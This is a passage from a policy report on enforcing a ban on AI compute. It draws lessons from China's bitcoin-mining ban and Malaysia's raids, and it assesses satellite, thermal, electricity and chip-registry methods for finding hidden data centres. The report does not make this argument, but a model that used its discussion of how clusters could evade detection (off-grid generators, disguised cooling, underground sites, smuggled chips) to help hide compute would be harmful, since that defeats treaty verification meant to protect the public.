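Closer monitoring would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. Tang and Tran warn that comparing accounts would expose academics, startups and ordinary companies to more logging and identity checks, and they want clear limits on what providers collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. Some members of their group reply that a threshold aimed at frontier training would affect only very large customers.

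That reply is convincing for the present threshold but much less so for one ten times lower. Renting 300 B300 chips, which have about as much compute as 760 H100s, would cost about $19 million a year at the late-November price, and a provider should know who is paying a bill of that size. At the lower threshold the bill would be about $1.9 million a year, which a university group or a small startup might well spend on chips. Lowering the threshold to catch divided jobs would therefore also cover many of the users the critics want to protect.

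The commercial cost falls heavily on Southeast Asia, where about 32 to 63% of data-centre capacity has links to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). Data-centre operators in Asia are now approaching American clients to replace the lost demand. The small fall in rental prices suggests that other customers could use many of the chips, but a half-built data centre with a suspended loan may fail before it finds them.

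Nvidia has long argued that strict controls give business to foreign rivals and that selling widely helps the United States keep its lead. Tang and Tran partly support this, since tighter conditions encourage Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips, which weakens American influence over them. But they also find that permission to sell H200s in China did not appear to change Beijing's push for domestic chips. If China wants to replace American chips anyway, lenient rental rules would give its developers access to them in the meantime without creating much lasting dependence.

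More worryingly, the rule might increase smuggling. Tang and Tran warned in February 2026 that companies shut out of the cloud might try to get the hardware instead. Black-market prices for B300 racks had already reached $2.8 million by early November, when Nvidia was tightening access to rentals (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). After the rule came out, sellers reportedly put thousands of B300s up for resale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

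If those chips come from rental data centres, the rule may have made some of them harder to control. A data centre can cut off a customer who rents its chips, but nobody can cut off access to a server that a Shenzhen dealer has sold for cash.

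## China's ban on bitcoin mining: a ban on computing facilities that was tried

American export controls have little force inside China, but in 2021 China's own government banned bitcoin mining, which, like AI computing, fills buildings with chips that use a lot of power. China had nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining shortly before the ban. Five years later it still has about an eighth, according to the latest industry estimate.

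Bitcoin's shared record of payments grows by one block about every ten minutes, and machines worldwide compete to add the next one. To win, a machine has to find a number that gives a result below a set target when combined with the block's data and put through a fixed formula. The only way to find that number is to keep guessing. The winner receives new bitcoin, so a miner's income depends on how many guesses its machines make per second, and its profit depends heavily on the price of electricity.

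The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate. Miners measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. They use purpose-built machines, such as the Antminer S21 Pro, which costs about $6,300 and draws 3.5 kilowatts, according to figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

### What China banned

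A committee of the central government ordered the crackdown in June 2021. Mines closed in several provinces and regions, including Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan, according to China Banking News. In September, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and ten other authorities issued a notice with detailed rules. It prohibited new mining projects and called for existing ones to close faster. Power companies could no longer supply miners, and new projects could not receive public money or loans.

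The notice also prohibited mines disguised as data centres, according to China Justice Observer. The notice told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and other digital industries, which stayed legal. An inspector inside the building can do this fairly easily, because a mining machine looks different from a server and does only one job. Identifying forbidden AI training would be harder, because the same chips also do permitted work.

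Local governments had to do most of the enforcement. The NDRC told them to set up monitoring systems and "clear out" any mines they found, Forkast reports, and threatened offenders with punitive electricity prices. Jiangsu province soon announced its own campaign against covert mining. But some local governments had previously offered miners tax breaks, so Beijing was relying partly on officials who had wanted the industry. The Communist Party made an example of one of them, Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, by expelling him after investigators found that he had supported mining.

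### The fall to zero and the return

The usual measurements of the ban's effect come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. This decline came before the ban, so some of the later decline might have happened without it.

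China's reported share then dropped to practically zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 22.3%, making China the second-largest mining country again. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) treats this as strong evidence of underground mining. It reports that the miners hid by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

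The Cambridge researchers infer where the machines are from data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. A few large pools locate their members by internet address and send the researchers totals for each country. According to the Cambridge Centre's description of its method, these pools have covered 32 to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the researchers assume that the rest is distributed the same way. Most of the pools used to be headquartered in China, so the sample may overstate China's share.

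A miner can also hide its location by connecting through a computer in another country. The data place 3.1% of the world's mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland, although the researchers know of no significant mines in either country. They suspect that many Chinese miners never stopped, and hid behind foreign addresses for the first two months of the ban. A distant connection reduces a miner's income, because a block that arrives late may earn nothing. As the miners grew more confident, they seem to have switched to intermediaries inside China.

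The totals support this explanation. The Cambridge Centre's country figures imply that the world hashrate rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. China's reported hashrate rose by about 30 EH/s in the same month, so reported mining in the rest of the world must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Miners are unlikely to have shut down that many machines abroad, or shipped them back to China, within a month. A good part of the "return" more probably came from miners changing the address they showed.

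But many machines did shut down that summer. Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear, and false addresses don't affect the estimate. The total fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, and by late December it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. Figures for a single day are unreliable because finding a block is partly luck, but the August average was also low, at more than a third below the December figure. The ban therefore had a large effect at first, though China's true share was probably never close to zero.

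### Mining in China since 2022

The Cambridge map stops in January 2022. CoinGeek points out that the centre's 2025 survey of mining companies has no figure for China. That is to be expected, since the survey asks companies to volunteer information.

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines data from pools with information on sales of mining machines and use of their software. Sales and software data are harder to distort with a false internet address, but Luxor does not publish enough detail for outsiders to check its country figures, which look heavily rounded. The table uses Cambridge figures up to January 2022 and Hashrate Index figures after that.

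| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – |
| April 2021 | 46% | – |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

China's share of global hashrate has roughly halved since January 2022, even though its own hashrate has almost tripled, because mining elsewhere grew even faster. Hashrate rose partly because new machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. The latest figures are from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot attributes this year's worldwide decline in hashrate mainly to a low bitcoin price, and thinks enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing underground mining in China.

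Even if every machine in China were as efficient as the S21 Pro, mining at 115 EH/s would take about 1.7 gigawatts, more than the IT power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site. Older machines would need more. China's government has strong control over its territory and power companies, but an illegal industry of that size still operates there.

In December 2025 the authorities shut down mines in Xinjiang, and about 400,000 machines went offline, according to Philpot's first-quarter update. China's estimated hashrate fell by 20 EH/s that quarter. That is only about a fifth of an S21 Pro's output per machine, so either most of the machines were old, many soon restarted elsewhere, or the count was too high. Producing the lost hashrate would have taken at least 300 megawatts, even on the newest machines, and 400,000 machines at 3.5 kilowatts each would have drawn 1.4 gigawatts.

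The lower figure is twice the power used by a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Some miners may have generated their own electricity, but it is hard to believe that no local official or power company knew about demand on that scale. If they knew, the ban's weakness in Xinjiang was local unwillingness to enforce it, and better detection would not have helped much.

### Malaysia's raids

Malaysia publishes much better official numbers, though for a different offence. Its police and national power company, Tenaga Nasional, pursue miners who steal electricity, usually by bypassing the meter. Between 2020 and August 2025 they found 13,827 premises where miners were stealing electricity, and the company lost 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), according to a written reply to parliament reported by Malay Mail (2025).

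Tenaga Nasional uses smart meters, which report electricity use frequently and automatically, to look for the thieves, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). A power company can use this data to compare the electricity it delivers to a neighbourhood with what its customers' meters record, and investigate any mismatch. Tenaga Nasional also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, according to Eng in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*, which should help it spot a landlord or tenant who starts again. Police carry out the raids with energy regulators and anti-corruption officers, DW reports.

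ChinaTechNews's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities carried out 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026, seizing 75,578 machines and arresting 629 people. That is an average of about 25 machines per raid, and at least three-quarters of the raids led to no arrest. The article also describes police crushing confiscated machines with a steamroller.

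The penalties look small compared with the profits. In July 2026 police in Johor arrested a manager and two technicians who had allegedly run 71 machines at four premises for a month and mined S$25,200 to S$31,500 of cryptocurrency, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). In another Malaysian case a man was fined S$36,000, about five or six weeks' income at the Johor rate. Losing the machines may well cost operators more than the fine. The raids continue, and in November police seized another 48 machines in the state of Perak, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*.

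A site with twenty-five modern mining machines draws nearly 90 kilowatts, enough to run about 60 to 90 H100s. That is around four or five times the number the MIRI draft would allow an owner to keep unmonitored. Malaysia's record shows that a power company can find thousands of sites this small.

But it may not find them quickly. The average loss was about $80,000 per site, which would pay for about a year of electricity for 25 modern machines at an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour. This estimate is rough, because the losses and the raids come from different counts and many of the machines were probably older. If a typical site did run for a year, the same power could have run 75 H100s for nearly long enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP.

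The method also works mainly because the miners steal electricity. A hidden AI cluster whose owner paid for all its electricity would leave no gap between the amount delivered and the amount recorded. The owner would have little reason to steal, since electricity is a minor part of the cost of running AI chips.

### Where mining and training differ

Each mining machine works independently. A pool sends it a small task and gets back a short answer, so an ordinary internet connection is enough, and 25 machines in a shop earn the same as 25 machines in a warehouse with thousands of others. If police seize one site, the owner's other sites keep mining. In frontier training, by contrast, the chips depend on one another at every step, and the average Malaysian site could not hold one copy of a model the size of GPT-4. Low-communication training reduces this difference, and a later section discusses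 by how much.

A mine also earns money from the first day. The Johor operation lasted only a month, and its owners would have made money if they had escaped with the machines. A training run costs money for weeks or months before the model is worth much. If inspectors close the site halfway through, the developer might save a partly trained copy and continue elsewhere, but it would need another large cluster. The risk of a raid should therefore deter developers more than it deters miners.

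This applies only to training. Someone who runs a finished model and sells the answers earns money straight away, and can do it with a few chips at each of many sites. Illicit inference would look a lot like illicit mining, so governments should expect it to be about as hard to suppress.

Costs also differ. The table uses an electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour, which the Cambridge Centre assumes in one of its examples, and $30,000 for an H100, the price implied by the replacement cost that Baker and colleagues give.

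| | Antminer S21 Pro | H100, with its share of other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $6,300 | $30,000 (chip only) |
| Power | 3.5 kW | 1 to 1.5 kW |
| Electricity per year | $1,500 | $440 to $660 |
| Electricity per year as a share of price | 24% | about 2% |

Miners follow cheap electricity because their profit depends on it. Before the ban, many of them moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season. A tenfold increase in the price of power would ruin a miner, who would have to pay $15,000 a year to run a $6,300 machine. After the same increase, the owner of an H100 would pay at most $6,600 a year, which someone determined to train a model could bear. China's punitive electricity prices would therefore do little against an AI cluster.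 Cutting off its electricity supply would still work, unless the owner had generators.

The high price of AI chips also makes seizures more damaging. Malaysian miners can replace seized machines fairly cheaply, but a developer who lost 10,000 H100s would have to find another $300 million worth of chips, and might be unable to if new chips were tracked effectively.

However, a government enforcing a mining ban can measure its effect more easily than one enforcing an AI ban could. Bitcoin's total worldwide hashrate is public, so China could see within weeks that its crackdown had shut down a large part of the industry. No comparable figure exists for AI training, so a government that closed every cluster it knew of would have no independent total showing how much training was still going on.

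### What carries over

China acted alone, so its miners could leave. The American share of world hashrate rose from 21.8% in June 2021 to 35.4% in August, though some of the increase may have been Chinese miners using foreign addresses. The Cambridge Centre attributes the quick recovery in worldwide hashrate to miners moving abroad. If a single country banned large AI clusters, chips and developers would probably move to wherever training stayed legal, which is a good reason for the MIRI draft to seek nearly worldwide membership.

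Enforcement also has to continue for years. As late as December 2025, a crackdown in one Chinese region shut down hundreds of thousands of mining machines, and Malaysia is still raiding shops after nearly five years of seizures. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the ban. China wanted to save energy and protect its financial system, and the fall in its share of world mining from 46% to 12% goes some way towards that. An AI ban might fail because of a single large cluster, but it could tolerate a great many small ones if they had no practical way to work together.

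Illegal bitcoin mines would make AI clusters harder to find. Malaysia alone found 13,827 illegal mines, about as many as the lower estimates for all data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Heat-sensing satellites and electricity records, which the next section covers, can reveal that a building contains many busy machines but not always what kind, so searchers who relied on them would spend much of their time raiding bitcoin miners. Either kind of site can also be converted into the other, at least with new cooling and networks. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

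Venezuela's government exempts itself from its own mining ban. It reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, but the country's estimated hashrate rose by a fifth that quarter, from about 5 to 6 EH/s. According to a specialist quoted by Philpot, the state runs most of the country's mines on power that the national grid cannot otherwise use, while the police pursue private miners who draw on the residential grid. An AI treaty could lead to the same result if governments closed private clusters and kept their own, and the MIRI draft's lighter checks at military sites would make that easier.

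## Finding data centres from satellites and public records

Malaysia's power company finds illegal cryptocurrency miners mainly because they steal electricity. To find an AI cluster whose owner pays for its power, an enforcer has to look for other signs, such as cooling equipment, power lines, permits, building work and heat. Epoch AI has used this kind of public evidence to locate nearly half of the world's AI compute. But most owners of those sites were not hiding them, and the signs become much weaker as sites get smaller.

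### What a large site looks like

Data halls and warehouses look alike from above, since both are very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Analysts tell them apart by what is around them. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units (boxes with fans on top), rows of diesel generators for power cuts, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites by a professional imagery analyst.

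The features vary between countries and companies. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, and so are most water-cooled chillers. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. A builder who wanted to hide a site could presumably hide it better, since Amazon did not choose that design to deceive anyone. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

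Construction is easier to see than operation. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof and install the cooling. Most projects take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Once the building is finished, little changes outside, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that an operating site may show no new activity except parked cars. A developer who moved chips into an existing factory would avoid construction, the most revealing stage.

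Public records fill some of the gaps. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the address, the owner, blueprints and the capacity of each generator. Developers already try to keep their names out of such records. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes companies working for as long as possible through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. They still have to apply for the permits, but a government running a covert project could waive the permits or keep them secret.

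### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft buildings.

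Next they date the construction from free, low-resolution images and buy sharper ones to count the cooling units and fans. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes one of the researchers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, on why cooling matters so much: it indicates power, and power indicates both compute and cost. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. Two more formulas lead to the number of chips:

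- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies
- number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

A building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 69,000 H100s at 1.45 kW each. If the researchers don't know which chips are inside, they assume the building holds the types its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

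The model's estimates are good where Epoch AI can check them. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. In other cases, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

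Epoch AI compares as many sources as it can. For Stargate Abilene, it had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. None of these sources shows what the chips are computing, and Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is renting them.

### Unlocated chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten based their analysis on an early version of this census, which covered sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI had traced many more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them.

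These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

| | H100e (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 | 100% |
| At sites Epoch AI had located | about 3.0 | 15% |
| Traced to a named owner | 15.7 | 78% |
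| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.4 | 17% |

The located chips are mostly also among those with a named owner, so the rows overlap.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the census with 13 sites in November 2025. It covered 75 sites by August 2026, and by early December its sites held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, up from 15%. Raising that share took a lot of searching, because the world's supply of chips was growing too. Many of the added sites had been operating or under construction in plain view before Epoch AI catalogued them.

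A chip can be missing from the census for several ordinary reasons. Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could add up to significant compute. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the "other owners" include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 MW of active capacity, along with government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and the US national laboratories. Some chips count as sold but are not yet in a data centre, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on.

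Data centres in China are harder to count. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe a database of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, most of which nobody outside the country had measured. They found that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15. The total is too uncertain for anyone to notice if one large cluster were missing from it.

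Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect that more research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, is similar in scale. But the limit holds only if the named owners' chips are still where they are thought to be. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. If the US government quietly took control of 100,000 of their chips, the ownership figures would not change. A chip registry, covered in the next section, would therefore have to record where each chip is as well as who bought it.

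### Comparing images with what owners say

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well it could check data-centre owners' claims against satellite images. On October 15, 2024, the company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before confirms this, showing disturbed ground inside a marked-out perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the building's "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase. Its timetable also slipped, from opening by September 2025 to finishing a first phase in December 2026.

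The other case is the original Colossus in Memphis. Its owner had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It later got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

In this case, outsiders found a real violation by looking, but conditions were unusually favourable. Gas turbines stand outdoors, the permit specified an exact number of them, and anyone may charter a plane in Tennessee. Chips are indoors, and a hostile government can keep foreign aircraft away.

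Everyone also knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since even the largest buildings may look too generic. A blind search would also be expensive, because commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. Major governments have their own satellites and could concentrate on land near power lines, but their analysts would still need a way to pick out the right buildings.

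Huawei's campus at Horinger is a better test of what outsiders can learn in a less open country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it building by building from the first land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026, when it had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. The researchers judged that a building was running when they saw coloured smears on its cooling fans or condensed water vapour above its cooling towers. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the fan blades move in between. One of the campus's three zones had too little cooling for AI work.

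But the researchers also used information that Huawei and local officials had made public. Land clearing began with a public ceremony, and a local government announced when one of the buildings had passed its completion checks. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, also cite Huawei documents as evidence that much of the campus is for AI. A secret campus of the same size would have similar fans and vapour unless its builders hid them, but analysts would have to work out its purpose without such documents.

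### What heat can show

Thermal satellites record infrared radiation, so they can show whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre pixels. The warm and cool areas show which chillers and transformers were working. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* examined a 50 MW building on the Vineland data-centre campus that had reportedly started up in October 2025. Drone photographs from the following March show all its rooftop cooling in place, but SynMax concluded from thermal data that it was not operating. Both companies sell this kind of analysis, so independent tests would be more convincing.

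Satellite heat images could help verify a treaty at declared sites. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to switch off chips when inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. A satellite could check that a whole building stayed cold, but it could not show what a warm building was computing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. It also lists ways to evade detection, including putting the site underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water (a later section considers a cluster on the seabed). Small sites may escape notice even without these measures. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, a 12-metre shipping container is three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

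### Automated searches and false alarms

A program that could search every satellite image of a country could find data centres without a lead. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier in 2025 to recognise data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it for their most important number. It identified every site in its sample that drew more than 10 MW and missed all four that drew less, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

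The sample therefore contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites there were, and how far to trust the perfect score depends heavily on that number. If there were 20, for example, a classifier that misses 14% of such sites would still have about a 5% chance of finding all of them.

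They do not give a false alarm rate either, and a search of a whole country would depend on it even more. Suppose a country has a million buildings that could hold a cluster, and ten of them do. A classifier finds all ten but also flags 1% of the others:

- false alarms: 1% of 999,990 ≈ 10,000
- chance that a flagged building is a real cluster: 10 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.1%
- time to inspect them all at 20 a year, the limit in the MIRI draft: about 500 years

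No inspectorate could visit every building on such a list, but image analysts could shorten it first. If each flagged building took ten minutes to check, one person could get through them all in about a year. If the analysts dismissed 99% of the false alarms, inspectors would still have 100 false alarms to visit along with the ten real clusters. At 20 inspections a year, that would take more than five years. To fit all the visits into one year, the whole process could wrongly flag at most one building in 100,000.

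### Electricity records

A second source of evidence would help most if its errors differed from those of satellite imagery. Data centres draw a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, so an enforcer could search utility records for large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would complement satellites well, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still use far more power than one.

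Many innocent sites have the same pattern, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cold stores. So do bitcoin mines, both legal and illegal. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 legal mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Many of these places also have large cooling systems, so a building that causes a false alarm in satellite images may well cause another in power records.

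Electricity records belong to utilities, which a state running a covert project probably controls. Wasil and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could steal grid data or measure grid activity themselves, then use a site's energy use to roughly estimate its computing. They expect this to reveal only large violations. A site with its own generators would not appear in the records, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively straightforward way to hide at any scale. Investigators could instead search satellite images for the site's fuel supply, exhaust and turbines, as in Memphis.

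### How small a site could be found

Koopmanschap and Barten judge how well the methods would work at four sizes:

| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large outdoor plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection |
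| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign | Harder still |

The sharp change below 10,000 comes mainly from cooling. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW cluster can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is suspicious.

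This clue is easier to avoid than the percentages suggest, because a large site doesn't need cooling towers. Colossus 2 used 121 air-cooled chillers for about 200 MW, so six or seven could cool a 10 MW cluster. That many might look odd beside a small building but would attract little attention on the roof of a large hospital or factory. Even this modest effort could probably push the practical limit well above 10 MW.

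The amount of compute that fits under the 10 MW limit also depends on the chips. 10 MW would run about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of compute to IT power, but only about 4,800 at Horinger's. If computation per watt keeps improving at its recent rate, the compute that fits under 10 MW will double about every two and a half years, so satellites will miss clusters with more and more compute unless the methods improve.

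Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have little evidence. Their 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't publish. They also say that deliberate concealment is understudied and that their conclusions about it are very uncertain.

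Whether these limits are good enough depends on how much compute the ban allows. Suppose satellites reliably found every site of 10,000 H100-equivalents and nothing smaller. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster just under that size would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, where Aguirre's and Miotti and colleagues' proposals ban training. It would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. A lenient ban could therefore be enforced largely through satellite searches, provided that hidden sites could not pool their chips. Under a strict ban, the searches could rule out only the largest violations.

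### Other tools that need no consent

Wasil and colleagues discuss satellites as one of five kinds of national technical means, the tools that a state can use without the other side's agreement. They give a precedent for each and a way that an owner might defeat it:

| Method | Precedent | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan inspections | Underground sites, concealed cooling |
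| Energy monitoring | Economists compare China's reported growth with its energy use | Disguise, or a site inside a power plant |
| Whistleblowers | The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards informants | Secrecy, a very small staff |
| Customs records | The US State Department checks the final users of exported arms | Domestic or older chips |
| Financial intelligence | American banks report suspicious payments | Shell companies |

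They are more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten in some respects, because they consider whether a method could work at all but mostly do not say how small a site it could find. Their main argument is that the methods have different weaknesses, so using several together could catch sites that each would miss alone.

The precedents support this argument better for checking known sites than for finding hidden ones. Nuclear inspectors use satellite images largely to evaluate what governments have already told them. Economists could conclude from energy figures that China had exaggerated its growth, but they didn't need to find a particular factory to do so. Informants, however, can supply an address. The American rewards for informants are 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

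Customs and financial records are also useful because they cover the chips rather than the building. A cluster of 1,000 H100s might look like a hotel's air-conditioning plant from above, but its owner still had to buy about $30 million worth of chips from someone. To find clusters too small for satellites to identify, an enforcer would probably do better to start with those purchases and trace the chips to the site.

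## Tracking the chips: registries and location checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many buildings. To track chips, an authority needs a registry of where each chip should be and a way to check that it is still there. Some researchers would go further and design chips that stop working unless the authority keeps renewing their permission.

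### A registry from factory to disposal

A chip registry records where each AI chip is and who owns it, from factory to disposal. Ansari compares it to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of nuclear material. It would work roughly like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a unique identity and reports how many it has made.
2. Whenever the chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer both report the transfer, and their reports have to match.
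3. Inspectors check from time to time that the chips are where the registry places them.
4. An owner who scraps a chip has to prove its destruction, as in the MIRI draft.

The number of chips made, minus the number destroyed, should equal the number confirmed at known sites. The authority can use any shortfall to work out how much compute is missing, and the last confirmed owner is the obvious person to question.

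A chip's identity has to be inside the chip, because people can move labels to dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, and a chip can use such a key to produce a digital signature that a dummy could not. Some proposals would keep the registry on a blockchain, which would make entries hard to alter later but would not show that they were true when made.

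### New chips and old ones

A registry works far better for new chips than for old ones. The authority can count new chips at the factory, before anyone can hide them, and as of 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips. For the millions of chips already sold, it has to rely on owners to declare them. Sales records can show who bought a chip, but not where it is now. Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, and their owners have the least reason to declare them.

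Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their existing chips, inspectors count them, and security cameras are then used to check that they stay in place. Governments could start this immediately, provided they let inspectors in. Any chips the inspectors missed would lose their value only slowly, and 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A rule with a limit of 10^27 FLOP could still work if the initial count were off by several thousand chips.

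### How a location check works

Inspectors cannot visit every site every week, so several researchers want the chips to confirm their own location. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring how long a chip takes to reply. This is less precise than GPS but much harder to fake.

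1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a signed challenge containing a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's registered identity and records how long the reply took.
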